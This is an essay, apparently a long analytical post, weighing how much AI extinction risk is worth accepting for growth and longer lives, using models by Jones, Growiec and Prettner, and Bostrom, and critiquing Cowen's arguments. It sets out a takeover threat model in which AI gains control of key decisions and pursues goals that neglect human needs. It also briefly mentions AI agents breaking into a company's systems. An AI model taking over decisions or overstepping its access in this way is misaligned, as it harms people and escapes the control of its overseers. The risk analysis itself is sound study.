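Coefficient Giving's *Abundance and Growth* gives two main reasons for the fund. First, growth has greatly improved living standards over the past few centuries, but complicated rules and slow institutions now raise costs and hold back innovation, often without anyone intending it. Second, recent political changes have created an opening to remove some of these barriers in the United States and other leading economies. The second reason implies that additional money can achieve unusually much at the moment, which could be true even if survival matters far more than growth.

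The fund supports housing reform, innovation policy, clean energy, and the abundance and progress studies movements. It is also interested in reforming clinical trials and making governments more capable. One of its grants gives Convergent Research $1.1 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki. Convergent Research helps set up research teams that each pursue one large technical goal and share the results as a public good.

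These projects carry very different risks. Letting more people live in productive cities raises incomes without making it much easier to engineer a virus. Faster clinical trials would bring forward both ordinary medicines and pandemic vaccines, so they serve growth and safety. Innovation policy is harder to judge, because Clancy estimates that it is worthwhile unless the pessimistic forecasts of extinction are right. A fund that wanted growth at the least risk could put housing and clinical trials first, and ask its science grantees to work on defences such as clean indoor air.

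## How much risk would be worth taking for AI-driven growth?

Safe kinds of growth are harder to pick out in advanced AI than in housing or clinical trials. Jones points out that the kind of AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten human survival. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, he asks how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for much faster growth.

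### A safe path and a fast path

Jones compares two futures. On the safe path, people do without advanced AI, and consumption per person grows by 2% a year. On the fast path, it grows by 10% a year, but there is a one-off chance, δ, that the AI kills everyone at the start. If consumption and population both start at 1 and gamma is above 1, the value of a path is

$$U(g,m)=\frac{\bar u}{\rho-b+m}-\frac{1}{\gamma-1}\cdot\frac{1}{\rho-b+m+(\gamma-1)g}$$

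Here g is the growth rate, m the yearly death rate from ordinary causes, b the birth rate, ρ the discount rate and ū the constant from Jones's formula for well-being. The fast path is the better bet as long as δ is below

$$\delta^* = 1-\frac{U_{\text{safe}}}{U_{\text{fast}}}$$

Jones sets both ρ − b and m at 1%, so the future loses 2% of its weight each year. He again values a year of life at six years' consumption. With gamma at 2, this makes ū equal to 7, and the calculation is

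$$U_{\text{safe}} = \frac{7}{0.02}-\frac{1}{0.04} = 325, \qquad U_{\text{fast}} = \frac{7}{0.02}-\frac{1}{0.12} \approx 341.7, \qquad \delta^* \approx 4.9\%$$

A world where everyone had already reached the ceiling of 7 would be worth 350. Ordinary growth provides 325 of that, so AI can add at most 25, however rich it makes people, while extinction would take away everything.

The table shows the largest acceptable risk for different values of gamma. Jones gives the figures for 2 and 3, and the other rows apply his method to lower values.

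| Gamma | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | Anything short of certain extinction | 59% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 32% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

Gamma matters so much because it determines how quickly further doublings of income stop adding to well-being. Jones finds it unappealing that someone with log utility would accept almost certain extinction for a chance at unlimited consumption, and he notes that much of the economics literature uses values of gamma above 1.

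But his most cautious results depend on a fairly high gamma. Freeman and Groom's range for Britain, 1 to 1.5, implies an acceptable risk of 10% to 36%.

The high figures also depend on fast growth lasting. Suppose the economy grew by 10% a year for 20 years and then returned to 2%, leaving people five times richer than they would otherwise have been. With gamma at 1, the acceptable risk would fall from 36% to 16%. With gamma at 2, it would fall only from 4.9% to 4.5%, since most of the benefit comes early. Uncertainty about whether growth will speed up also lowers the acceptable risk. If the AI had only a one in four chance of raising growth to 10%, and otherwise left it at 2%, someone with log utility should accept a risk of 12.5%.

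### What if AI also helps people live longer?

The table's last column assumes that AI halves the ordinary death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With gamma at 2, the fast path is then worth about 458 instead of 341.7, and the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%.

If AI also extended lives, people would be trading a risk to life for more life, which doesn't lose value as quickly as extra goods do. Jones (2025) says in his lecture slides that only the total risk of death matters, whether it comes from cancer or AI.

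Longer life accounts for nearly all of this increase. If AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%, someone with a gamma of 2 should still accept a risk of 26%. Faster growth adds only three percentage points. If limiting an AI to medical research made it much less dangerous, building it would be far better than building a general one.

The comparison also assumes that without AI, the death rate would stay at today's level forever. If ordinary medicine would halve it in 50 years, the acceptable risk falls from 29% to 20%. If halving it would take only 20 years, the acceptable risk falls to 12%.

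Giving the future more weight lowers the risk worth taking if AI doesn't extend life, and raises it if AI does. When Jones discounts the future by only 0.55% a year, someone with a gamma of 2 should accept a risk of just 3.1% without longer lives, even for unlimited consumption, but 91% with them. The second figure is so high because Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In another example, he fixes the number of births each year and ignores both discounting and growth. Doubling everyone's lifespan is then worth a 50% risk.

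Even a 50% risk is too high for people who care about every generation, because they could wait for a safer AI instead of building a dangerous one today. If they waited a century, they would lose only a small part of a long future, as Bostrom argued in 2003.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse than that, and treating it as worse would lower all of these figures.

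### Why do similar models disagree so much?

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner examine the same choice in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They consider transformative AI, which would do every economically valuable task better than people. They divide the route to disaster into four steps: such AI arrives (p₁), it takes over the most important decisions (p₂), and either its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃) or they begin well but nobody can correct them when they go wrong later (p₄). The total chance of disaster is

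$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

If each of the four probabilities is one half, the total is about 19%.

AI could take over without being hostile. Companies and armies might hand decisions to AI because rivals that did so were faster and cheaper. The AI might then pursue a goal that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water or breathable air. It might also stop working after people had come to depend on factories they no longer understood.

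Growiec and Prettner believe the economy can grow explosively only if AI takes over, because human decisions would otherwise slow growth. On their view, people can't get the largest benefits without the danger that a takeover brings. If people could keep control and still have much faster growth, they would not face such a stark choice.

Their estimates of acceptable risk are far lower than Jones's once gamma (which they call theta) is above 1. Suppose that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% and the discount rate is 3%. A planner with a gamma of 1 would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction, but this falls to 0.28% at a gamma of 1.5 and about 0.001% at 2. With gamma at 1.5, raising the AI growth rate from 5% to 40% increases the acceptable risk only from 0.11% to 0.30%.

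Much of this caution comes from how they measure consumption. They count it in multiples of a subsistence minimum, at which life is worth no more than death. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For someone who lives on $40,000 a year, the minimum would be less than a dollar a year, and they would already be so close to the ceiling that more money could add almost nothing. With gamma at 1.5, a year of life would be worth about 430 years' consumption, or $17 million, compared with the $250,000 that Jones takes from American figures.

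If the minimum were $400 a year instead, the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 6% with gamma at 1.5, and from 0.001% to about 0.5% with gamma at 2. So the claim that a gamma above 1 rules out almost all risk is much less general than it looks. With gamma at 1, the choice of minimum matters less, and the two models give roughly the same results.

Unlike Jones, Growiec and Prettner allow for danger that comes later. They ask how soon certain extinction could follow a boom and still leave the planner willing to build AI. With gamma at 1.5, 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, the answer is 196 years. Few people would call that a good bargain for humanity, but the planner accepts it because, at 3%, well-being 196 years from now counts for less than 0.3% as much as well-being today. At a discount rate of 0.2%, extinction would have to be over 3,500 years away, and with no discounting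 the planner would refuse no matter how far away it was.

They also consider a hazard that mounts with growth, perhaps because the AI keeps adding side effects that its fixed goals don't tell it to prevent. In one version, the yearly hazard is

$$m(t)=\varepsilon\ln C(t)$$

where C is consumption and ε measures how strongly wealth adds to the danger. If consumption starts at the minimum and grows at rate g, humanity's expected lifespan after the takeover is

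$$ET=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2\varepsilon g}}$$

With ε at 0.0001, that is about 560 years at 5% growth and 230 years at 30%. Extinction is certain eventually, and faster growth brings it sooner. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people pay to reduce the hazard as they get richer, but here nobody can do so any longer.

With gamma at 1.5 or 2, the planner would refuse this AI unless ε were practically zero. Growiec and Prettner then try a hazard that levels off. With gamma at 1.5 and the same growth and discount rates as before, the planner would accept the AI only if the hazard leveled off below about 0.9% a century. This result again relies on the implausible minimum.

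The people who decide may not weigh risk as the planner does. Growiec and Prettner suspect that political leaders and heads of AI companies are unusually willing to take existential risks, and that rivalry leads them to take more. Jones also suggests in his slides that entrepreneurs may not be very risk averse. A founder with a gamma of 1 could sincerely believe that taking a one-in-three existential risk was good for everyone, even though most of the people at risk would refuse it.

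### Build it now or wait?

Even if the risk is low enough to make AI better than no AI, waiting could be better still. Suppose that gamma is 2, AI doesn't lengthen lives and the risk of extinction is 4%. In Jones's model, building AI now is worth 328, compared with 325 for never building it. But if ten years of safety work would halve the risk, waiting is worth 331. If AI does lengthen lives, building it now is worth 440 and waiting is worth only 424, because people die during the delay. Jones mentions the option of waiting but doesn't model it. Houlden (2024) added it in a forum extension of *The AI Dilemma*. After Houlden later corrected an error in the code, some pauses turned out to be worthwhile.

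Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) centres its argument on longer life. It counts only people already alive, and its numbers differ greatly from those in his 2003 essay. Without superintelligence, about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares the decision to build it to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

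He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Building it immediately would raise life expectancy if the risk of universal death, x, satisfied

$$(1-x)\times 1{,}400 > 40, \qquad x < 97\%$$

The 97% limit depends on counting the year 3000 as heavily as next year. At a discount rate of 3%, which Bostrom uses in later versions, the limit falls to about 44%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33% without discounting. Bostrom also assumes that a superintelligence that doesn't kill us will cure ageing.

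Bostrom is more interested in timing. In a simple version of his model, people die at a yearly rate m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ afterwards, and safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe at a yearly rate s. People alive today should wait until the risk has fallen to

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+s}$$

With 40 years of life left, m₀ is 2.5%, and m₁ is about 0.07%. Suppose that the risk starts at 50%.

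- If s is 10%, they should wait about nine and a half years, until the risk is 19%.
- If s is 50%, they should wait less than five years, until it is about 5%.
- If s is 1%, they should build it immediately, because too many of them would die before it became much safer.

Bostrom likewise finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, and that the best delay is usually less than ten years.

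These dates are averages, and the best date varies from person to person. With s at 10%, someone with ten years left to live should accept the 50% risk almost at once, while someone with 60 years left should wait about 13 years, until the risk is below 14%. Bostrom argues that prioritising the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But an earlier launch would expose the young, who could not opt out, to a risk that is too high for them.

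The change is much greater if the aim is humanity's survival. The relevant downside of waiting is then the chance that something else destroys humanity first, not the number of people who die of old age. If this background risk is 0.1% a year and s is 10%, the best policy is to wait until the risk from AI is about 1%, which takes 39 years. With the same safety research, launching in under ten years could be justified for people alive now.

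*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, but that people who care about their own survival should accept a higher risk. Safety research could therefore backfire. If a new technique lowers the risk from 60% to 15%, a self-interested developer might launch a system that is still far too dangerous for humanity.

Bostrom favours moving quickly to the first capable systems and then pausing for months, or perhaps a few years, before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go fastest just after those systems exist, when researchers can study them directly and use them to help with the research. Testing would help decide when to end the pause. The plan works only if someone can stop at the right moment, and Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could drive AI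 development into secret or military programmes.

His case for speed would also weaken if medicine improved without superintelligence. He calculates that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would now. This is another reason to develop medical AI first.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. In the forum discussion of the paper, a critic expected people to quote its surgery metaphor in support of acceleration while ignoring everything the calculation leaves out. The reply was that counting only present people isn't the right view all things considered, but is worth studying as one part of a more plausible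 view.

I think the reply is fair about the method, but the critic is right about the danger. Most people care what happens after they die, and the calculation gives that no weight. But it does show that delay harms people, which advocates of slowing AI sometimes forget.

### How much is it worth paying to lower the risk?

People can also spend money on making AI safer while others develop it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the covid pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous.

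US government agencies commonly value a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. The $100,000 doesn't include any value placed on future generations.

How much to spend then depends on what the money can achieve. Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years and supposes that safety spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. If total spending over the decade equals X years of GDP, the remaining risk is

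$$0.5\% + 0.5\%\times 0.5^{X}$$

The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. That adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones changes the assumptions one at a time and gets results from 5.9% of GDP, if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if he counts one future generation as large as the present one. He also runs 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, which give an average of 8.1% of GDP. In about 65% of the runs, spending at least 1% is justified, but in a third no spending is, usually because the risk is small and money does little to reduce it.

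As spending on risk reduction becomes more effective, the best amount to spend can rise and then fall. If spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend is 7.2%. The share rises to 15.8% if that spending would remove 50%, but falls to 12.5% at 80%, because people no longer need to spend so much.

These effectiveness figures are guesses and may be much too pessimistic. In Jones's main case, cutting the risk by the first tenth of a percentage point costs about a third of a year's GDP, or roughly $9 trillion for the United States. Shulman and Thornley put the price of a cut that size at $400 billion. If they are right, the country could buy more safety for a far smaller share of its income.

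Safety research also probably couldn't make good use of 16% of GDP, since too few people are trained to do it. But most of the cost of covid was activity that people gave up, and the cost of accepting slower or more restricted AI could likewise count towards the 16%. Jones told Gilson (2026) of Stanford's business school that he can't say exactly what the right number is. His calculation supports spending far more than the $100 million a year that Ord estimated was spent on all existential risks, unless the danger is very small or money can hardly reduce it.

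### What is the actual probability?

The table compares the main results.

| Source | Who counts | Gamma | Growth with AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* | Present and future people, with discounting | 2 | 10% | 4.9% risk, or 29% if lives double in length |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Humanity, discounted at 3% | 1.5 | 30% | 0.28% risk |
| Bostrom, simplest case | People alive now, without discounting | Not used | Not modelled | 97% risk |
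| Jones, on safety spending | People alive now | 2 | Not modelled | Spend 15.8% of GDP against a 1% risk |

These models calculate how much risk would be worth taking, but not how likely AI is to kill everyone, so we have to compare their results with estimates from elsewhere. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Growiec and Prettner list estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to above 95%, by Yudkowsky. The superforecasters' estimate is 0.38%.

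With gamma at 2 and no gain in lifespan, AI-driven growth would be worth the risk at the superforecasters' estimate but not at the researchers' median. If lifespans doubled, it would be worth the risk at either estimate.

Many published estimates are also for the chance of disaster by some date, which is lowered by the possibility that nobody builds such an AI by then. When all four of Growiec and Prettner's probabilities are one half, the overall chance of disaster is 19%, but the chance once AI has taken over is 75%. The acceptable risk should be compared with the 75%, so someone who quotes 19% may be much more pessimistic about building the system than they sound.

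A second model in *The A.I. Dilemma* shows how much a small error in gamma could matter. Jones assumes that people can run the AI for as long as they like, with 10% annual growth and a constant yearly risk of extinction. They should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With a 1% risk, that ratio is 10. Someone with a gamma of 2 should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has reached 4%. Someone with log utility (a gamma of 1) should continue for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer.

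If the risk is 2% a year, the ratio is only 5. Americans already value a year of life at six years' consumption, so they should switch the AI off immediately, even with log utility. A poorer person might still want to keep it on. Someone who lives on $20,000 and has a gamma of 2 values a year of life at only two and a half years' consumption, and should want to continue for about five years, at a total risk of 10%. Jones made up both yearly risks as illustrations, and nobody has evidence good enough to tell a 1% risk from a 2% one.

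## What does Cowen say about AI risk, and do his arguments hold?

Jones's results depend on a probability that nobody can measure. Cowen goes much further and thinks that estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe is the wrong way to decide what to do, and that development should go ahead. Cowen (2023) made this case in "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history", a post on Marginal Revolution from March 2023.

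### Taking the plunge

Cowen begins by claiming that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history". Their country dominated much of the world, which kept them fairly safe, and technology never changed radically. He says that AI will bring radical change, and that events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end American dominance and the safety it provided.

He then argues that nobody can forecast where such a change leads. No one who saw the first printing presses, he says, could foresee that they would bring the scientific and industrial revolutions, but also the writings of Lenin and Hitler and perhaps the wars of religion. He thinks people who predict that AI will kill everyone cannot foresee its effects either, so he recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely. He also thinks that long discussion makes people too gloomy, because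 it is easier to describe how a society might be destroyed than how it will hold together.

Cowen rejects the objection that nobody should board a plane without knowing whether it can land, because he thinks the old stability is ending whatever Americans do about AI. If they hold back, he argues, they will face the upheaval without the benefits, and China may build the most powerful systems. He sees no prospect of an international agreement when countries can't make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine. If Americans go ahead, he expects them to at least get cheap intelligence, help against other existential risks and perhaps a longer period of American dominance. He still supports work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures.

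In a November 2023 Bloomberg column, which Advisor Perspectives reprinted, Cowen adds that AI is more likely to lower existential risk than to raise it, because better science helps with other dangers. He mentions a Stanford economist's attempt to weigh the risk of extinction against higher productivity, and says such exercises leave people "pretty scared". He would rather assume that nobody will stop AI and ask how to make it safer.

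### Does not knowing make it safe?

The blogger Scott Alexander accused Cowen of a "safe uncertainty fallacy", reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, things will probably be fine. Cowen does come close to this when he calls existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future. Many distant possibilities can add up to a likely one. If AI could end in catastrophe in 50 ways, no two of which could happen together, and each had a 0.5% chance, the total chance would be 25%.

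Cowen also makes fun of nine-part arguments built on concepts from old blog posts. He is right that long chains of reasoning are fragile. If each of nine steps is 80% likely once the earlier ones are granted, there is only a 13% chance that all nine hold. But 13% is higher than the median estimate in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doesn't think the danger depends on a chain. In his reply to Cowen, he argues that once the intelligence that shapes events is no longer human, most outcomes are terrible by his values, whatever the details. This is too strong as it stands, because most possible outcomes could be terrible without a terrible outcome being likely. Developers don't pick an AI's aims at random. They train it, test it and sell it to customers who want it to behave. Mowshowitz's conclusion therefore depends on whether training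 will still work on systems cleverer than the people who train them.

Cowen isn't consistently agnostic either. In the essay he expects AI's good effects to considerably outweigh the bad ones. In the column he expects AI to reduce existential risk, but concedes that there is no scientific way to measure whether it will. If nobody can foresee the results of AI, optimists can't either. His main evidence is that fire and the printing press turned out well, but people can look back only on technologies that humanity survived. If ten past inventions had each carried a 5% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had a 60% chance of getting through all ten, and the survivors would see ten successes.

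Alexander's charge doesn't refute the whole essay, though. Someone could think AI is very dangerous and still agree with Cowen's conclusion if they also thought holding back was at least as dangerous.

### Uncertain history and testable machines

In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner accepts much of Cowen's view of history. He expects AI to bring great benefits, wants the United States to stay ahead of China, and thought the six-month pause some people proposed in 2023 would achieve little. But he points out that AI as capable as people could act like 100 million of the world's smartest researchers, and that someone could set them to work on a biological weapon. He therefore treats such AI as the most powerful weapon anyone has ever made.

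We can ask whether such a weapon is under reliable control without predicting the course of history. Aschenbrenner recalls that stray geese nearly triggered nuclear warning systems early in the Cold War. If the builders of nuclear missiles had admitted that all the missiles might launch by accident, the public would have been right to object. He says AI developers are in a similar position because they have no convincing plan for controlling systems that are better than people at most things.

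I think this is the best reply to Cowen, because it separates predicting where a technology will lead from checking whether a particular machine works. An engineer in 1910 could test whether a wing would break, even though nobody could have foreseen what aircraft would do to warfare or tourism.

Aschenbrenner also notes that Cowen had been just as agnostic about AI progress. A year earlier, Cowen had said that forecasts of very powerful AI made his head hurt, and then the progress came. Many of the people who foresaw it were building the systems, and they now worry about controlling them. Their success suggests that forecasting AI is not hopeless, but it is weaker evidence that they are right about the danger, because predicting how capable a system will be is different from predicting what it will do. Some experts, such as LeCun, also think the risk is tiny.

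Aschenbrenner puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over 20 years. He wants a crash programme of alignment research, modelled on the American effort to produce covid vaccines, and independent auditors to test new models. If a model could do catastrophic damage and failed its safety checks, the company would hold it back until it passed. Cowen also wants more safety research, so they disagree less in practice than the rhetoric suggests. Their practical disagreement is over whether a failed test should delay a release when China is close behind. In his essay, Cowen doesn't name any test result that would make him wait.

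### Would holding back just let rivals win?

The argument from rivalry is the part of Cowen's case that least depends on forecasting what AI will do. Suppose that American AI carries a risk a of existential catastrophe and a rival's AI carries a risk b. If the United States holds back, the rival builds its AI with probability q. The risk is then

$$\text{hold back: } qb, \qquad \text{go ahead and stop the rival: } a, \qquad \text{go ahead and don't: } a + (1-a)qb$$

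Suppose an American system would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a rival's system would have a 10% chance, and the rival has an 80% chance of building one if America holds back. Holding back then leaves a risk of 8%. Going ahead cuts this to 5% if the American lead keeps the rival from building its system. If the rival is still 80% likely to build it, the total rises to 12.6%. So Cowen needs some reason to think that building the first system protects people from the second. An AI that found and repaired weaknesses in the world's software might give some protection, but he doesn't develop the point.

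A country that leads in AI can also choose how fast to develop it. If the United States is two years ahead, it can use one of those years for testing and still finish first. Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead provides only a little time and can be used only once, which is a reason to choose carefully when to use it.

TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (16 March 2026) summarises Cowen's argument that nationalising AI would hand the lead to competitors, because private companies built the strongest models and governments have a poor record with advanced software. He may well be right, but this argument is about who should build AI, and private companies can also move too fast.

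### Where are the models?

Cowen has pressed the pessimists to produce formal models. In the November 2023 column he complains that, unlike climate scientists, they have no large body of peer-reviewed research to support them, and says that in another context people might call this pseudo-science.

Economists have since built more models of how much AI risk is worth taking, but a narrower version of Cowen's complaint still holds, because nobody has a tested model that estimates the probability of disaster. Climate scientists can check their models against long temperature records, but no such record exists for superhuman AI. The lack of a tested model is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but it doesn't make a low estimate more accurate than a high one.

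Cowen has no formal model to support his claim that AI lowers total risk. If AI adds five percentage points of risk over the next century, it has to remove more than five points elsewhere to lower the total. Cowen mentions asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks combined at about 0.01 percentage points, so almost all of the reduction would have to come from engineered pandemics and war. AI could help people make vaccines, but Cowen accepts that it could also help terrorists make a weapon. War is the danger he fears most, and better science doesn't obviously prevent it. He hopes that longer American dominance will help, but that is a political forecast, and he says himself that nobody can foresee the future.

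Cowen advises people to think about the next step instead of the probability of doom. But to decide how much to spend on safety, or how long to test a model, they still need some idea of how large the risk is.

### Half a percentage point

Cowen expects AI to change work and status a great deal, but to add only about half a percentage point a year to American growth. He gave this figure in an interview of 12 January 2026, which TBPN Digest summarised. He thinks roughly half of the economy, including government, non-profits, higher education and health care, resists being made more productive. He repeated the forecast in a keynote posted on the blog New Savanna on 3 June, in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), saying that "human bottlenecks" will limit the rise in growth to half a point, from about 2% to 2.5%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler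 Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reports a related view from May, that the main problem will be adjusting to a new reality, not mass unemployment.

The economics of bottlenecks supports part of this. If people need many different things in combination, making some of them free raises output only so far. In a simple version of the idea, AI makes a share s of the economy a times as productive and leaves the rest alone, so that output is multiplied by

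$$\frac{1}{s/a + (1-s)}$$

If 2% of the economy became free, output would rise by only about 2%. It would double if half became free and rise tenfold if 90% did. Conversable Economist (2026), in a 7 August post on calculations by Jones, also predicts modest effects for at least a decade or two. AI can't create land or natural resources, and organisations and politics may be slow to change.

But a sluggish half of the economy can't alone explain Cowen's estimate that AI will add only half a percentage point a year to growth. If the other half's output became free to produce over 30 years, total output would double, adding 2.3 points a year. Half a point a year for 20 years implies that AI makes the responsive half less than a quarter more productive. So Cowen must also expect slow change in the industries that welcome AI. That was more plausible when AI mainly helped people write and code.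 In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, his co-blogger Alex Tabarrok (September 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem, though he still unloads his own dishwasher. AI could keep transforming mathematics while housework, hospitals and planning offices hold back measured growth.

### Does modest growth weaken the case for speed?

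By Cowen's own reasoning about compounding, an extra half a point of growth a year is significant, as long as it lasts. But under this forecast, growth can justify much less risk. The table repeats Jones's calculation with growth rising to 2.5% instead of 10%, and with no change in life expectancy.

| Gamma | Acceptable risk if AI raises growth to 10% | Acceptable risk if AI raises growth to 2.5% |
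|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 3.4% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 2.2% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.85% |

Aschenbrenner's 5% is above every figure in the last column, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is below all of them. Longer lives would raise the limits a great deal, as they do in Jones's results. But Cowen counts health care among the slow-changing parts of the economy, so he can't expect that benefit soon.

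Cowen doesn't discount future well-being, which makes him willing to accept more risk than the table suggests. If we count the next four centuries without discounting, a permanent half-point rise in growth justifies a risk of up to 9%. If the extra growth lasted only 20 years and people then kept the higher income, the limit would be about 1%.

A modest growth forecast also means that delaying AI does little harm. If AI will add half a point a year, a one-year delay leaves people about 0.5% poorer than they would have been. With gamma at 1, the loss over four centuries equals about a third of a year of today's well-being, while extinction would destroy about 660 years' worth. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 2,000.

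Cowen could answer that an AI too weak to speed up growth is also too weak to kill everyone. This argument has some merit, and a tenfold fall in the danger would roughly offset the smaller benefit. But the bottlenecks he describes hold back useful work much more than they hold back harm. A hospital needs approval to change how it treats patients, while the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 did so without waiting for approval.

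Cowen has two other reasons for wanting to develop AI quickly. One is China, and the other is the government's debt. He calls AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis and otherwise expects inflation of about 7% over the next decade. If his growth forecast is right, his case for fast AI has to depend mostly on these two reasons, and it has much less to do with *Stubborn Attachments* than it first appears.

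### Why don't the worriers short the market?

Cowen's favourite test of whether people really believe in an AI catastrophe is to ask if they have shorted the market, meaning bet that prices will fall. He says in the 2023 column that pessimists almost always tell him they haven't. If they say they don't want to gamble, he replies that, given their views, the bet would be a hedge.

In August 2026 Cowen quoted a fuller answer from the writer Tom Chivers, who felt that the challenge almost deliberately missed the point. Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea, but sees a real chance that it kills everyone, which would make shorting pointless. Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) that worriers could keep most of their money in shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options far "out of the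 money". These give the owner the right to sell shares at a price well below today's, so they cost little and pay well only in a crash. Cowen believes many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, include a period of panic in which the owner could cash in before everyone dies.

Whether the put is worth buying depends heavily on that belief. Suppose a put costs $1 and pays $100 if the market crashes. It breaks even if the chance of a crash is 1% each year. Someone who sees an additional 1% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, and expects half of all such catastrophes to begin with a crash, should value the put at $1.50 and buy it. If only one catastrophe in 20 begins with a crash, the put is worth $1.05, and trading costs could easily cancel the gain. Cowen's confidence about how an AI disaster would unfold is also hard to reconcile with his radical agnosticism.

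Cowen's case for buying puts would be stronger if he appealed to the altruism of people who worry about AI. If a frightening AI accident caused a crash, the puts would pay out when money for safety work might do the most good. Personal hedging is a weaker reason, because money is of little use to someone who expects to die soon.

Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered the challenge on 10 September. People worried about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off well, and some recommend options that pay if the whole market soars. They believe AI will transform the world and that this might lead to extinction, and for an investor the first belief matters more. Yglesias says the opposite of their view, in financial terms, is that AI is a bubble. He admits it is a little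 embarrassing for them to sound so much like the optimists. Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reposts an earlier essay with the same conclusion, "The end times portfolio is long".

Cowen had already rejected answers of this kind. He calls long positions easy bets because shares can earn a normal return even if their owner is completely wrong. He has a point, since profits on Nvidia suggest that the buyer was right about AI's progress, but not that AI is dangerous. His own test has the same limitation. It measures whether pessimists are sincere, and AI would be just as dangerous if they were all hypocrites. People can also show sincerity by giving something up. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that two Anthropic employees resigned and warned about the company's approach to safety.

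Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, answered Cowen with arithmetic around the beginning of October. He calculates that a pessimist's valuation of the American stock market comes to about 20 times next year's profits, which is roughly its actual price. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If companies pay out all their profits, the ratio of price to profits is

$$\frac{P}{E}=\frac{1}{R+h-G}$$

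Here R is the return investors demand, G is the growth rate of profits and h is the yearly chance that profits stop permanently. Someone who demands 8%, expects profits to grow by 3% and sees no danger will pay 20 times profits. So will someone who demands the same return but expects 8% growth and a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe, or about 40% over ten years. These inputs are only illustrative, but because both views lead to the same price, a calm stock market can't show which one investors hold.

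The calculation assumes that both investors demand the same return. Savers who expected an economic boom or an early death would demand a higher return. Interest rates are harder for the pessimists to explain, as Shapira acknowledges in the title of the next part of his discussion, "Interest Rates: Where Cowen Has Me".

### What interest rates can reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if people expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high. This would be true whether they expected the AI to be aligned or not. A saver who expects to be much richer gains less from extra money later, and one who may be dead may never spend it, so both need a higher rate to make saving worthwhile. With consumption growing at rate g, the real rate is

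$$r=\rho+h+\gamma g$$

where ρ is pure time preference, h is the yearly hazard of extinction and γ is the gamma of earlier sections. The Treasury's discount rate has the same structure. The table sets ρ at 0.5% and gamma at 1.25.

| What savers expect | Growth | Yearly hazard | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has no effect | 2% | 0 | 3.0% |
| Cowen's forecast | 2.5% | 0 | 3.6% |
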